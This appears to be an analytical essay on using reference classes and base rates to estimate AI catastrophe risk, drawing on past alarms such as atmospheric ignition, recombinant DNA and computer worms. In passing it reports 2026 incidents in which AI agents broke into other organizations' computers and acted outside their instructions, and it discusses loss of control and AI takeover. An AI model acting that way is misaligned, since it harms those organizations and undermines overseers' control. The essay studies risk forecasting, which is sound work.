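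AI Impacts looked for occasions when scientists considered whether their own research might end the world, and found five. One is AI itself, and another, the dispute over sending messages to extraterrestrials, is unresolved. That leaves atmospheric ignition, recombinant DNA and the RHIC collider, none of which ended in disaster. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of disaster in the next case by adding one to the number of disasters and two to the number of cases, then dividing. Zero disasters in three cases gives 20%. A reader suggested two more cases: the quarantine of Apollo astronauts in case they brought back germs from the Moon, and the fear of accidental nuclear war. Zero in five gives 14%. Someone who instead collected 100 failed predictions of doom would get about 1%.

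The facts about AI are the same in each of these calculations. When a class contains no disasters, the result depends only on how many cases someone has listed.

Counting years instead of warnings gives yet another estimate. No technological apocalypse occurred in the 84 years from 1942 to 2026, which implies a chance of about 1.2% for the next year and about 50% for the next 84 years. If the outcome is human extinction, the count is always zero because of observer selection, since nobody would be alive to count an extinction that had happened.

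### Four classes and what they assume

The table applies Laplace's rule to four classes that people often compare with AI. The first count is an invented round number, and the others come from well-known cases.

| Class | Outcome | Count | Laplace's rule | Assumption about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed predictions of doom | The predicted doom happens | 0 of 100 | 1% | The warning comes from a habit of fear, whatever the evidence |
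| Feared physical chain reactions | The reaction sustains itself | 0 of 5 | 14% | Known laws limit how far the process can go |
| Self-spreading things that people released | It spreads out of control | 5 of 5 | 86% | AI can copy itself or keep running without its developers |
| Encounters between stronger and weaker societies | The weaker side loses control | 8 of 8 | 90% | AI will be far more capable than people and have its own aims |

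These percentages measure different outcomes, and none of them is an estimate of the risk from AI. Most of the difference between them comes from decisions made before counting.

A comparison class made up only of failed predictions has a base rate of zero by definition. A useful class would include all predictions of doom, and someone would then have to decide which ones failed. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) traces the first popular fear of a technological apocalypse to the years after the First World War, when writers across the West worried that increasingly powerful weapons would destroy civilization. The next world war killed more than 50 million people, and civilization survived. The prediction failed if only the end of civilization counts, but it looks much more accurate if mass death also counts.

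The five feared chain reactions are burning air, burning seas, strangelets, black holes and vacuum decay. It would have been silly to give each a 14% chance based on the record of the others, because physicists had much better evidence from calculations and cosmic rays. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI. The list also leaves out the chain reaction in uranium, which physicists predicted and then started on purpose in 1942. Including it would raise the 14% to 25%.

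The table lists five things that people released and that then spread by themselves: the Morris worm, Code Red, Slammer, the npm worm and the 1977 flu. All five got out of control for a time, but none came close to ending civilization, and the estimate for that outcome based on this class is 14%. These cases are famous because they spread, so the count leaves out releases that died out, such as any engineered bacteria that leaked from a laboratory sink in the 1980s. AI belongs in this class only if it can sustain itself once it gets out. The agents that attacked Hugging Face depended on OpenAI to launch more of them.

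The eight encounters come from *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay written with extensive help from AI. They include Pizarro's capture of the Inca Empire with a few hundred Spaniards and the British colonization of Australia. The essay looked for precedents in which a similar pattern had caused serious harm, so all eight were certain to be harmful. A fair sample would include Ethiopia, which defeated an Italian invasion in 1896, and Japan, which industrialized without becoming a colony.

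The essay also mentions invasive species, such as the brown tree snake in Guam. Ecologists have tried to count the introductions that failed as well as those that succeeded. By an old rule of thumb, one introduced species in ten establishes itself in the wild and one in ten of those becomes a pest, or 1% overall. For birds, mammals and freshwater fish moved between Europe and North America, Jonathan Jeschke and David Strayer found in 2005 that about half established themselves and about half of those spread widely, or roughly 25%. So the base rate can vary by a factor of 25 even within one kind of encounter, partly because becoming a pest and spreading widely are different outcomes.

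An obvious objection to comparing AI with conquerors is that conquerors arrive with their own plans, whereas companies design AI models and can test them before release. The essay's better examples partly answer this objection. The East India Company came to India to trade and gradually took over governing, and a Ming general let the Manchus through the Great Wall to help him fight rebels. These cases resemble a slow loss of control, in which people hand over decisions one at a time.

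### Arguing from past panics

algon33, in *The Doomers Were Right*, sums up a common argument against worrying about AI. People once warned that television would destroy reading, that coffee shops would destroy the social order and that books would ruin memory. The world has thrived anyway, so we should distrust anyone who wants to stop a new technology. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has compared fears of AI doom to the old fears about coffee.

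Recombinant DNA is a more serious example. Nautilus' *Will Humans Be Able to Control Computers That Are Smarter Than Us?* (2015) asks whether AI is just the latest technology to cause such a scare. It recalls the biochemist Erwin Chargaff, who warned of the "awesome irreversibility" of genetic engineering, and Liebe Cavalieri, who suggested that the Nobel committee refuse to give prizes for it. The article says that history proved such critics conclusively wrong, but also that biologists prevented the predicted doom by being extremely careful. These claims conflict, and for ordinary genes in weakened bacteria the evidence favors the first. The article still ends by allowing that, with AI, it may be better to be safe than sorry.

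The blogger Scott Alexander answered the coffee argument in 2024. He wrote that one false alarm proves only that false alarms happen, which everyone already knew. People have also worried too little about some dangers, such as tobacco and leaded gasoline. To conclude anything from the false alarms, someone would have to show that they are more common than neglected dangers, and Alexander doubted that anyone had.

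Alexander then noticed that his own side argues the same way. People who worry about AI like to recall that Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This shows that experts can be wrong about what is impossible, but it hardly shows that superhuman AI is possible. He concluded that the value of an example depends on how someone found it. A case drawn at random from all past warnings would be slight evidence, but one that someone sought out to support a conclusion they had already reached is worth almost nothing.

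The argument from past panics would be much stronger if someone took a fair sample of warnings and found that few came true. Hansen and Tickner's study of supposed false alarms is a reason not to assume that a fair sample would show this.

### Hanson's comparison with economic history

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has a more careful historical argument. He compared how long the dominant form of life or economy took to double in size in each era. Animal brains doubled every 34 million years, the population of human hunters every 230,000 years, farmers every 860 years, and the modern economy about every 15 years. Each new era grew about 60 to 270 times as fast as the one before. If the next era speeds up by the same factors, its doubling time would be between three weeks and three months. According to Yudkowsky, Hanson once expected a week or two. *AI Risk Again* (Hanson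 2023) gives "every few months or faster", with AI as the most likely cause.

Hanson therefore does not expect AI to be a minor invention. But he doubts that a single project could suddenly become more powerful than the rest of the world combined, because it would have to keep its key discovery from every competitor, coordinate itself at an enormous scale, and have goals of its own that its developers' tests had missed. In the earlier transitions, large parts of the world grew together. He adds that people have feared the imminent automation of all work about every 30 years since the 1930s, and were wrong each time. With about three earlier scares, Laplace's rule would still leave a 20% chance that the current fear is right.

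Robin Hanson bases his view of how AI will behave on economics. In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he argued that many competing organizations would supply AI, and that law and competition would push them to monitor it closely. He expected the worst failures to resemble military coups or managers stealing from shareholders, which are bad but usually leave the rest of the world intact. He also thought it was too early to prepare, because nobody in 1500 could have done much to control the weapons and organizations of the twentieth century.

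*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* objects that science advances by finding mechanisms and that similarity to the past is irrelevant. But Hanson also relies on mechanisms, namely competition and legal liability, and a better test of his argument is whether they have worked. In 2026, competing companies with a lot to lose took days to months to discover that their models had broken into other organizations' computers. That counts against his confidence in monitoring, though not against his doubts about a sudden takeover. One of his earlier judgments has held up less well. AI Impacts recorded him as saying that, from an outside view, the AI boom of the time looked no different from previous ones and that human-level AI was probably at least a century away.

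Hanson also accepts an outcome that many people would call losing control. He wrote in Quillette that if AI systems gradually came to own more of the world's wealth, people might live comfortably but no longer be central to running civilization. His comparison is mainly a reason to expect the change to be gradual and lawful, and he is less troubled by it than most people are.

### Reference class tennis

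Yudkowsky called Hanson's argument an example of "reference class tennis". A commenter with the username taw had compared belief in an intelligence explosion to other beliefs in a coming new world, which had supposedly never come true. Hanson preferred to compare AI with farming and industry. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose a comparison, he would pick the origin of life and the point at which human design began to outpace evolution, and would conclude that people who expect things to go on much as before end up looking foolish. The three comparisons predict, in turn, little change, very fast economic growth, and a complete break with the past, so one of them will probably seem the obvious choice in hindsight.

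He thinks a reference class is proper only if the past cases resemble the new one as closely as they resemble each other. Past years' Christmas shopping is therefore a fair guide to this year's, but the invention of agriculture is too unlike self-improving software to be one. He would rather reason from causes, even if this allows only weak and vague predictions.

Hanson replied in the comments that he had never tried to end the discussion with one projection. He thought the difference between the inside and outside views was one of degree and depended on how well people had tested the concepts they used. So he wanted to know how well others had predicted with the concepts Yudkowsky favored, such as "intelligence" and "self-improving", which is a fair request. Yudkowsky's standard rules out most grand historical comparisons, including his own, which has two cases, but that doesn't show that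 reasoning from causes works any better over decades. Drexler reasoned from causes in 1986, and nobody has built the replicators he described.

In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, argued that the dispute is partly about words. He had read that people have to use the outside view to understand a sudden AI takeoff because nobody has ever seen one. He thought this was backwards, because a reference class, a set of similar past cases, is most useful when such cases exist. He listed eight things that people called the outside view, including extending a trend, deferring to experts and distrusting anything that sounds weird. A well-known forecasting model by Ajeya Cotra appeared on both this list and his list for the inside view. He estimated that only about 20% of uses of "outside view" involved a reference class, yet the others benefited from that method's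 good reputation. He wanted people to drop the phrase and name their method.

A reviewer thought this went too far, since people also misuse the word "truth". Another reader found the terms useful for distinguishing arguments about patterns from arguments about mechanisms. But naming the method takes only a few words, and it helps readers quickly see when a forecast that sounds statistical isn't based on any statistics.

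### Whether any class is good enough

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, reject comparisons with past cases as a guide for governments. They accept that no set of past cases is a perfect match. Estimates of the risk of a car accident might differ by 20% depending on the data, which is good enough for an insurer. Political events are harder to match with past cases. In 2015, the possibility that Greece would leave the euro could be compared with failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency. Human extinction caused by AI is even less like anything on record. Researchers have tried comparing it with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps predict whether people will build superhuman AI or lose control of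 it.

Astronomers can estimate how often a catastrophic asteroid impact should occur because they have recorded thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as energy rises. Forecasters have no such relationship to extend for AI, so they have to rely on judgment. In a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among forecasters with excellent records on other questions. The two groups spent the tournament trying to persuade each other, but few people changed their minds.

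They also argue that no one can tell which forecasters to trust. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability, and another who also knows it but never gives a number below 1%. If the two answered different questions, they would need to make about a trillion forecasts, under one common scoring method, before we could be 95% sure that the better one would score higher. The number is that large mainly because using different questions adds a lot of luck to the scores. If both forecast the same events, all with true chances below 1%, a rough calculation suggests that about a thousand forecasts would be enough. People could therefore test who is good at judging rare events in general, but not whether anyone's forecasts of extinction are accurate.

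Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to such forecasts in research or private decisions. They object to governments imposing restrictive rules, such as limits on releasing AI models openly, based on numbers that nobody can justify to the people the rules would burden. This is a convincing argument against treating 10% as a measurement. It does not show that governments should act as if the risk were low, because a small number would be just as hard to justify. Paul Berg's committee had no probability estimate when it asked for the 1974 moratorium.

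Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, nevertheless tried to do what Narayanan and Kapoor think impossible, by combining several classes. The starting probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on the classes and how they are combined. For AI gaining control of the resources people now hold, it is 5% to 60%. The first range is so wide that it supports Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism. Still, most of these comparisons make loss of control look considerably more likely than extinction. That finding is useful because people who argue about "AI risk" without saying which outcome they mean may disagree less than they think.

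In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a 2005 mailing-list exchange, one participant suggested a reference class for events that supposedly have none. It would contain every past prediction of an event unlike anything before, and researchers could count how often the predicted event happened. Another participant replied that if no class is obvious, people can't make one up and call it an outside view. A fair count would be interesting, but it would group the atomic bomb with every small sect's predicted apocalypse.

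### Asilomar, feature by feature

Grace took a narrower approach in her 2015 case study, which compared the Asilomar conference with work on AI safety. She had asked Alexander Berger, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, what made AI safety work look unpromising to him. She chose six features and checked whether Asilomar shared them.

| Feature | Recombinant DNA, 1975 | AI safety, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
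| How new was the danger? | Partly new, but natural germs and introduced species offered some guidance | Newer, with feared outcomes such as rule by machines |
| Were leading scientists worried? | Many were, and they led the response | Fewer were, and AI researchers rarely led |
| How complicated was the argument? | Complicated and speculative | About the same |
| Were the precautions useful only if the danger was real? | Mostly, apart from better laboratory safety | Some were, some were not |
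| Could people learn from mistakes? | Hardly, since nobody can recall a germ | Hardly |
| How far off was the danger? | The experiments were ready to begin | Fifteen years or more |

Grace found the largest difference in the last row. Asilomar's organizers were busy with experiments that were already possible, and she found no sign that they had prepared for anything more distant.

The comparison is closer now than it was in 2015. Prominent AI researchers have signed public warnings, and many of the people building the systems now think the danger is less than fifteen years away. AI developers have also had failures in 2026 that did limited damage and that others could study, so they have more feedback than biologists had in 1975.

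Asilomar is a fair comparison for only some questions about AI. It is good evidence that scientists in a small field can agree to stop their experiments and keep to the agreement. It is almost no evidence about whether AI is dangerous, because the weakness of laboratory bacteria has no bearing on software. It also doesn't show that the precautions would have worked against a real threat. Grace imagines organisms that escape about once a month until new rules halve the rate. The rules would prevent half the harm if the organisms caused stomach aches, but if a single escape would destroy civilization, they would delay its destruction by only about a month.

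The Future of Life Institute borrowed Asilomar's name and location in 2017 for an invitation-only meeting that produced 23 principles for AI. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, argue that it also repeated the original meeting's faults by letting the people who develop a technology decide which of its problems deserve attention. Biologists had paused before they wrote rules, whereas the institute published principles first and called for a pause six years later. Blue and Hogan report that when Asilomar's organizers and others met again in 2000, they concluded that the model no longer suited even biology, partly because so many scientists now had commercial interests. That is a serious problem for the comparison with AI, where the leading developers are companies with far more money at stake than Berg's colleagues had.

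### How to count without choosing the answer

Choosing a comparison class always involves judgment, but people can make it harder to pick the class that gives the answer they want, mainly by deciding which outcome to count and which cases belong before they start counting. Of the six warnings from atmospheric ignition to gain-of-function research, evidence has settled all but two, those about nanomachines, which nobody has built, and gain-of-function research. If we count only the other four, computer worms are the one case of escape from control, so Laplace's rule gives 2 ÷ 6, or 33%. If the outcome is a worldwide catastrophe, the count is zero and the figure is 17%. Adding the 1977 flu as a fifth case raises the figure for escape to 43%. Each choice is defensible, so someone who chooses after seeing the results can justify any of these three figures.

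It also helps to say how the cases were found. Those six are famous and well documented, and a list of forgotten warnings might look quite different. Anyone who collected examples such as coffee or Cortés to illustrate a point should say so, and readers should then ignore any percentage calculated from them.

Comparing estimates from several reference classes shows how much the result depends on the choice of class. When the estimates range from 1% to 90%, as in the table of four classes, averaging them would hide the disagreement about whether AI is more like a rumor, a reaction, a germ or a rival.

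A base rate is only a starting point, and evidence about the new case should change the estimate. Suppose one person starts at 1% and another at 20%, and both learn something that is ten times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. Their estimates should rise to about 9% and 71%, which are still far apart. If it is a thousand times as likely, they should rise to 91% and 99.6%, and their choice of reference class no longer matters much. Strong evidence of safety should lower estimates in the same way, which is why the calculations about whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere outweigh any list of past alarms.

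The break-ins of 2026 showed that AI systems sometimes act outside their instructions, whichever past cases we compare AI to. Our judgment of whether people could stop a far more capable system still depends mostly on which cases we choose.

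## What distinguished unfounded alarms from warnings that mattered

Comparisons with past cases can put the chance of disaster anywhere from 1% to 90%, depending on which cases people count. History would be more useful if the warnings that came true had looked different at the time from the ones that didn't. People could then check a new warning for the same features without first deciding which past warning it resembles.

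The table compares the earlier cases and AI on seven features that might distinguish unfounded alarms from warnings that mattered. "Insiders" are people who worked in the field they warned about, and "reviewers" are people who assessed the danger.

| Case | Specific mechanism | Safe way to check | Built or being built | Small escapes first | Warning from insiders | Reviewers gained from reassurance | New facts made the danger look | Outcome |
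|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignition of the atmosphere | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Smaller | Unfounded |
| Recombinant DNA (ordinary genes in weakened bacteria) | Yes | Mostly | Yes | None known | Yes | Yes | Smaller | Unfounded |
| Particle colliders | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Smaller | Unfounded |
| Computer worms | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No formal review | Larger | Real, but milder than feared |
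| Self-replicating nanomachines | Partly | Partly | No | No | Yes | Some did | Smaller | Nobody built them |
| Mirror bacteria | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes | No | Disputed | Undecided |
| Gain-of-function research | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes, of natural viruses | Partly | Some did | Mixed | Undecided |
| AI | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some did | Larger, since 2026 | Undecided |

Only the first four warnings have been settled. Three were unfounded and the one about worms was real, so a feature can distinguish real warnings from unfounded ones only if the worm warning differs from the other three in that respect.

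### Marks that do not separate true warnings from false ones

Insiders have raised both unfounded alarms and warnings that mattered, so insider status does not distinguish the two. Edward Teller was helping to plan the atomic bomb when he raised the unfounded fear that it might ignite the air. Fred Cohen was studying computer security when he warned about viruses, and his concern was justified. Insiders often notice a possible danger first because they know what their colleagues are about to try. But they may raise it before anyone has looked for an answer, so an expert's question is a reason to do the calculation but only weak evidence that the danger is real.

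A specific mechanism doesn't help much either in telling warnings that mattered from unfounded alarms. Physicists described in exact detail how a strangelet could destroy the Earth, down to the size of the ball the Earth would become. Detail makes a warning easier to check and probably more persuasive, but it doesn't make the warning more likely to be true.

People can confirm or dismiss a warning sooner when they have a safe way to test it. Calculations and evidence from cosmic rays reassured physicists, while Cohen's supervised trials showed that computer viruses spread alarmingly well. Nobody has a safe test of the most important step in the warnings about gain-of-function research and AI, and, as one would expect, those two arguments have dragged on. Researchers cannot release an altered flu virus to see whether it causes a pandemic, and they cannot yet test whether people could stop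 an AI system far more capable than they are.

Whether a technology already exists affects how urgent a warning about it is, but not whether the warning is correct. Brookhaven's collider was finished and harmless, and mirror bacteria may prove dangerous even though nobody has made any.

The reviewers' interests are harder to judge, because nobody formally reviewed the danger of computer worms before 1988. In all three unfounded cases, the people who gave the reassurance wanted the work to go ahead, and they were right. A conflict of interest is therefore poor evidence that a reassuring answer is wrong. But other people could check those answers against measured reaction rates, infected mice and the surface of the Moon. The dispute over gain-of-function research depended much more on judgments about how well precautions work, and Ron Fouchier's estimate of the risk from his own laboratory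 was millions of times lower than his critics'. Interests matter most when the evidence is incomplete and people have to rely on judgment. AI Impacts quotes a sensible proposal by the physicist Adrian Kent that scientists should agree on acceptable risks well in advance, in debates that include experts with no stake in the experiment.

### Two marks that do

Only computer worms had small escapes before a large one. The Xerox worm had crashed about 100 machines years before Robert Morris released his. Spafford adds that people were writing viruses for Apple II computers by 1980, and that one, Elk Cloner, spread more widely in 1981. Such an escape is direct evidence that a process can sustain itself under real conditions, and nobody ever had that evidence for burning air or strangelets.

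The absence of small escapes is reassuring only if small escapes are possible and people would notice them. Vacuum decay could not happen on a small scale, and an engineered bacterium might have leaked many times and died out unnoticed. A small escape also does not show how bad a large one would be. SARS has escaped from laboratories, which shows that containment can fail but not that an altered flu virus would spread among people.

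Worms also differ from the other three cases because new facts strengthened the warning instead of weakening it. Nitrogen turned out to fuse less readily than the 1946 report assumed, and most animal genes turned out not to work in bacteria. With computer viruses, Cohen found that they could spread even through a system designed to protect military secrets, and then proved that no program could detect them all. Nuclear fission, which is not in the table, fits the same pattern as worms. In 1939 physicists found that a splitting uranium nucleus releases more than one neutron on average, which made a chain reaction look more likely, and three years later they started one.

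A single new fact can mislead. String theory made it seem more plausible for a while that colliders could create black holes, and the lowest safety factor calculated for igniting the atmosphere, 1.6, was smaller than the physicists who calculated it would have liked. Several independent findings that point the same way are much better evidence. This test is somewhat circular, since new evidence is how people find out whether any warning is true, but they can apply it before the outcome is known.

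AI shares both marks with computer worms. In 2026, AI agents broke into other organizations' computers, and what investigators learned afterwards mostly made the behavior look worse, although the companies could still shut the systems down. The resemblance supports the claim that AI systems will sometimes get past the limits people set, but it is little evidence that the result will be a catastrophe. None of the settled cases ended in one, so the table can't show which marks would predict it.

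### How easily luck could produce this pattern

With only four settled cases, the table alone is weak evidence for the two successful marks. If every mark were meaningless and someone filled in the table by tossing a coin, a given mark would have a 1 in 8 chance of separating worms from the other three cases. With seven marks, the chance that at least one would do so is about 61%, and the chance that at least two would is about 21%. The two successful marks still deserve some trust because there are good reasons to expect them to work.

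Hindsight affects the table's entries too. In 1974 a worried biologist might well have taken SV40 antibodies in Paul Berg's laboratory staff as a sign of a small escape. The entry is "none known" because the virus was natural and no engineered bacterium is known to have spread, a distinction that is easier to draw now.

A list of famous cases also leaves out correct and useful warnings about dangers that engineers spotted and fixed before anyone else heard of them.

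### Larger collections of warnings

Allan Mazur, a researcher at Syracuse University, tested similar criteria on 31 public controversies over health and technology between 1948 and 1971. Another researcher, Edward Lawless, had already compiled the list, so Mazur could not choose cases to suit his conclusion. Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken, according to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*.

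Warnings that began as ordinary research at a recognized scientific institution were true more than twice as often as those from officials or campaigners. Warnings were also more often true when the news was not already full of other health scares. Efforts to gain publicity made no difference to how often warnings were true, so hype is not a reason to dismiss a claim.

Mazur's first result seems to conflict with the table, where insider status failed as a guide, but he compared scientists with other people, while most of the table's warnings came from scientists. His scientists were also reporting research they had done. Teller and Berg were raising questions that research had yet to answer, while the 2024 warning about mirror bacteria, with its long technical report, is closer to Mazur's successful type. Even so, his signs would have misjudged one of the most influential warnings of the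 period, *Silent Spring*, the 1962 book about pesticides that Rachel Carson wrote as an independent author, soon after several other scares.

Hansen and Tickner approached the question from the other side, by asking how many supposed false alarms deserved the name. Their 88 cases divide as follows:

| Category | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The science was unsettled | 32 |
| No regulator acted on the alarm | 11 |
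| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 |
| False positive | 4 |

The four false positives were the 1976 swine flu, the sweetener saccharin, irradiated food, and the crop disease southern corn leaf blight. If the 11 alarms that regulators ignored were also all false, there would be 15 false alarms and 28 real risks. False alarms would then make up 35% of those 43 cases, compared with Mazur's 42%.

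The figures of 4 in 88 and 35% don't apply to warnings in general, because most of the cases came from a few books by Mazur and by critics of regulation. If anything, such a list should contain more false alarms than usual, so the number of real risks is striking.

However, the count of real risks is disputed. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) published an earlier version of the study, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, and Cox (2007) replied in the same journal within months. His reply, *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed the attempt to count but objected that the study used questionable criteria and labeled many highly uncertain risks as real. The list partly supports his objection. It counts the flavoring monosodium glutamate as a real risk, although food regulators generally consider it safe. It also calls the 1959 scare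 over weedkiller on cranberries unsettled, while Resources calls it false. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

Two of the four false positives among the 88 cases involved diseases that failed to spread as feared, although few of the cases concern anything that multiplies. One of these diseases, corn blight, returned in 1971 but did much less damage than the year before, probably because the weather had changed. Four false positives are too few to prove anything, but such false alarms are what one would expect from diseases close to the threshold at which they can sustain their own spread. Most of the other cases concern chemicals, whose harm is limited by how much people release, so their record is a poor guide to runaway technology.

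### Wildavsky's opposite conclusion

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky looked at many of the same scares and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. *But Is It True?* (Wildavsky, 1997), first published in 1995 after his death, covers cranberries, saccharin, DDT, dioxin, asbestos in schools, acid rain and global warming, among others. The *New York Times Book Review* wrote that, apart from damage to the ozone layer, he found claims of imminent catastrophe "mostly false, unproven, or negligible".

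Much of the disagreement is about how large a harm must be to count. Hansen and Tickner classify a risk as real if something is hazardous and people or nature are exposed to it, however small the damage. They include acid rain because a federal research program found that it had harmed some sensitive mountain forests in the eastern United States. The same program found no known damage to most forests. It is therefore fair to call the claim that acid rain was destroying America's forests exaggerated, but wrong to call acid rain harmless.

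Wildavsky is most convincing about tiny doses of chemicals, where a real hazard can still hurt almost nobody. He was seriously wrong to put global warming among the doubtful scares, because it is by far the largest danger on his list. His record also shows why it is risky to judge warnings as a group, since someone who has correctly dismissed ten small scares may be too ready to dismiss the eleventh.

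### Clarke and Eddy's Cassandras

In their 2017 book *Warnings*, Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism chief, and R. P. Eddy proposed a way to recognize good warnings. They studied experts who had correctly predicted disasters and been ignored, and named them after Cassandra, the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed. These experts included a hurricane researcher who warned that New Orleans would flood and an accountant who warned that Bernard Madoff's investment fund was a fraud.

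Clarke and Eddy derived a "Cassandra coefficient" from these cases. It covers four subjects: the warning, the people who must act on it, the person who gives it, and the critics who reject it (The Washington Times, 2017). Garber (2017), in *Warnings*, a review in a defense journal, counts 24 factors and notes that an analyst must weigh them subjectively because there is no formula.

Clarke gave a simpler version in a talk that MIT's *Why we should welcome warnings* describes. The person giving the warning should be a recognized expert, rely on data, and ask other experts to prove them wrong, and those experts should fail. The last condition works well on the settled cases. Teller and Cohen were both willing to be challenged, but the results differed. Bethe proved Teller wrong within weeks, while nobody managed to refute Cohen.

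Many of the 24 factors concern why people ignore warnings. Decision-makers may be too busy, dislike the expert's personality, or assume that something that has never happened never will. People can ignore a false warning for the same reasons. For example, strangelets have never destroyed a planet, as far as anyone knows, but this lack of precedent was no sign that the fear of them was sound.

The selection of cases is a deeper problem, because a study of correct warnings cannot show what distinguishes them from incorrect ones. A reader of The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras*, in which Clarke summarized the book, pointed out that he could start a blog for every major city and predict an economic crash in each. He would be right about a few and should still be ignored.

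A professional investor tried the method in Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018). He knew of thousands of competent people who warn that some company is in trouble, and could see little difference between their good and bad predictions. The coefficient would have led him to give the warning about Madoff, one of the book's own examples, fairly low priority. It gave "a firm 'maybe'" for each of the other warnings he tried, including one about the dangers of "dihydrogen monoxide", a joke name for water.

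Clarke and Eddy also recommended a small White House office to look for dangers that no agency is handling, and they included AI among seven possible future catastrophes. The office would be cheap and could work without their coefficient, by asking what people have checked about each warning and what they could check next.

### When a mistaken warning justifies a precaution

A precaution is reasonable if its expected benefits outweigh its drawbacks, given what people know when they decide. It can therefore be reasonable even if the warning that prompted it turns out to be wrong. People discussing old alarms often argue as if a false alarm proved that nobody should have acted.

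According to AI Impacts, Berg said in 2015 that his committee's members had believed the experiments "probably had little or no risk", but that nobody could say the risk was zero. They asked for a pause anyway. The danger was not real, but a short pause was reasonable because the committee could hardly have learned more without doing the experiments.

Hansen and Tickner defend the saccharin decision in the same way. In 1977 the United States required warning labels on saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later concluded that people do not react as rats do, but anyone who wanted saccharin could still buy it in the meantime.

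A correct warning can also lead to a bad precaution. The Morris worm was a real danger, but some administrators responded by shutting off email, which also blocked the repairs sent by email.

Many philosophers argue that scientists who assess a risk should consider how much harm a mistake would do, which could mean accepting weaker evidence when a missed danger would be terrible. MacGillivray (2019), in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, rejects this and defends risk assessment that is neutral about values. The collider dispute supports his position, because readers could judge the Brookhaven reviewers' margin of error for themselves once the reviewers had stopped calling it comfortable.

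### A needless pause against a missed danger

A simple calculation shows how likely a danger has to be before a precaution is worth taking:

minimum probability = cost of precaution ÷ (loss if the danger is real × share of the loss prevented)

Hansen and Tickner's figures make the 1976 swine flu program a useful test. Officials expected to spend $135 million. The 1968 flu pandemic had cost the United States about $3.9 billion, and the 1957 pandemic about $7 billion, counting deaths, medical care and lost work. If vaccination would have prevented half of such a loss, the program was worth its price as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 7% by the 1968 figure, or 4% by the 1957 figure. As far as experts then knew, every new flu strain had caused a major epidemic, so it was reasonable to believe the chance was above 7%.

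That justifies making the vaccine, but not necessarily injecting it into 40 million people before the virus had reappeared. One adviser suggested storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic, but others thought distribution would then take too long. When British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, only four developed symptoms, all minor. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases, six of them fatal, of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease that was more common among the vaccinated. Stockpiling now looks like the better choice, and it was defensible even then.

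The calculation treats a danger as either real or not. A National Academies report makes the same point about an early analysis of cancer risks, which compared the consequences of wrongly banning a safe chemical with those of wrongly allowing a harmful one. Chemicals vary in how harmful they are, and runaway technologies would too.

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* points out that the costs of prevention are usually definite and immediate, while the harm from doing nothing is vague, spread among many people and slow to appear. It dates the first clear warning about asbestos to 1898, but people kept dying from exposure throughout the following century.

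Needless precautions can also do hidden harm, as Wildavsky stressed. In an article for Econlib, he and his son Adam complained that people who demand precaution assume the precaution itself does no harm. The history of irradiated food supports them. American officials withdrew approval for irradiated bacon in 1968 and approved no further foods until 1983, which counts against Hansen and Tickner's suggestion that regulators can quickly catch and correct excessive rules. Germs that irradiation might have killed presumably made some people ill in those years, but nobody can identify those people.

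The Wildavskys preferred what they called resilience, which means building up wealth and knowledge, learning from harm when it comes, and recovering. They contrasted it with anticipation, which requires people to know in advance what will go wrong, how likely it is and how to prevent it. Resilience worked fairly well against computer worms, because each outbreak did limited damage and defenders learned something from it. It is no help against a harm that nobody survives, and little help against one that cannot be reversed, such as a mirror bacterium established in the soil.

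The calculation is hard to apply to harms of that kind. If the possible loss were a thousand times as large as in the swine flu example and the precaution cost the same, a 0.007% chance would justify it. Nobody can reliably tell a 0.007% chance from zero for something that has never happened, so the formula could be used to justify almost any precaution against almost any imagined catastrophe. People therefore have to decide which warnings deserve action by whether there is evidence for the mechanism and how easily they could get more, rather than by the size of the feared loss. A pause of several months to run a decisive test does little harm even if the danger proves imaginary. An indefinite ban is much harder to justify on the same evidence, because the harm it does keeps growing and it may prevent the research that would show whether it is needed.
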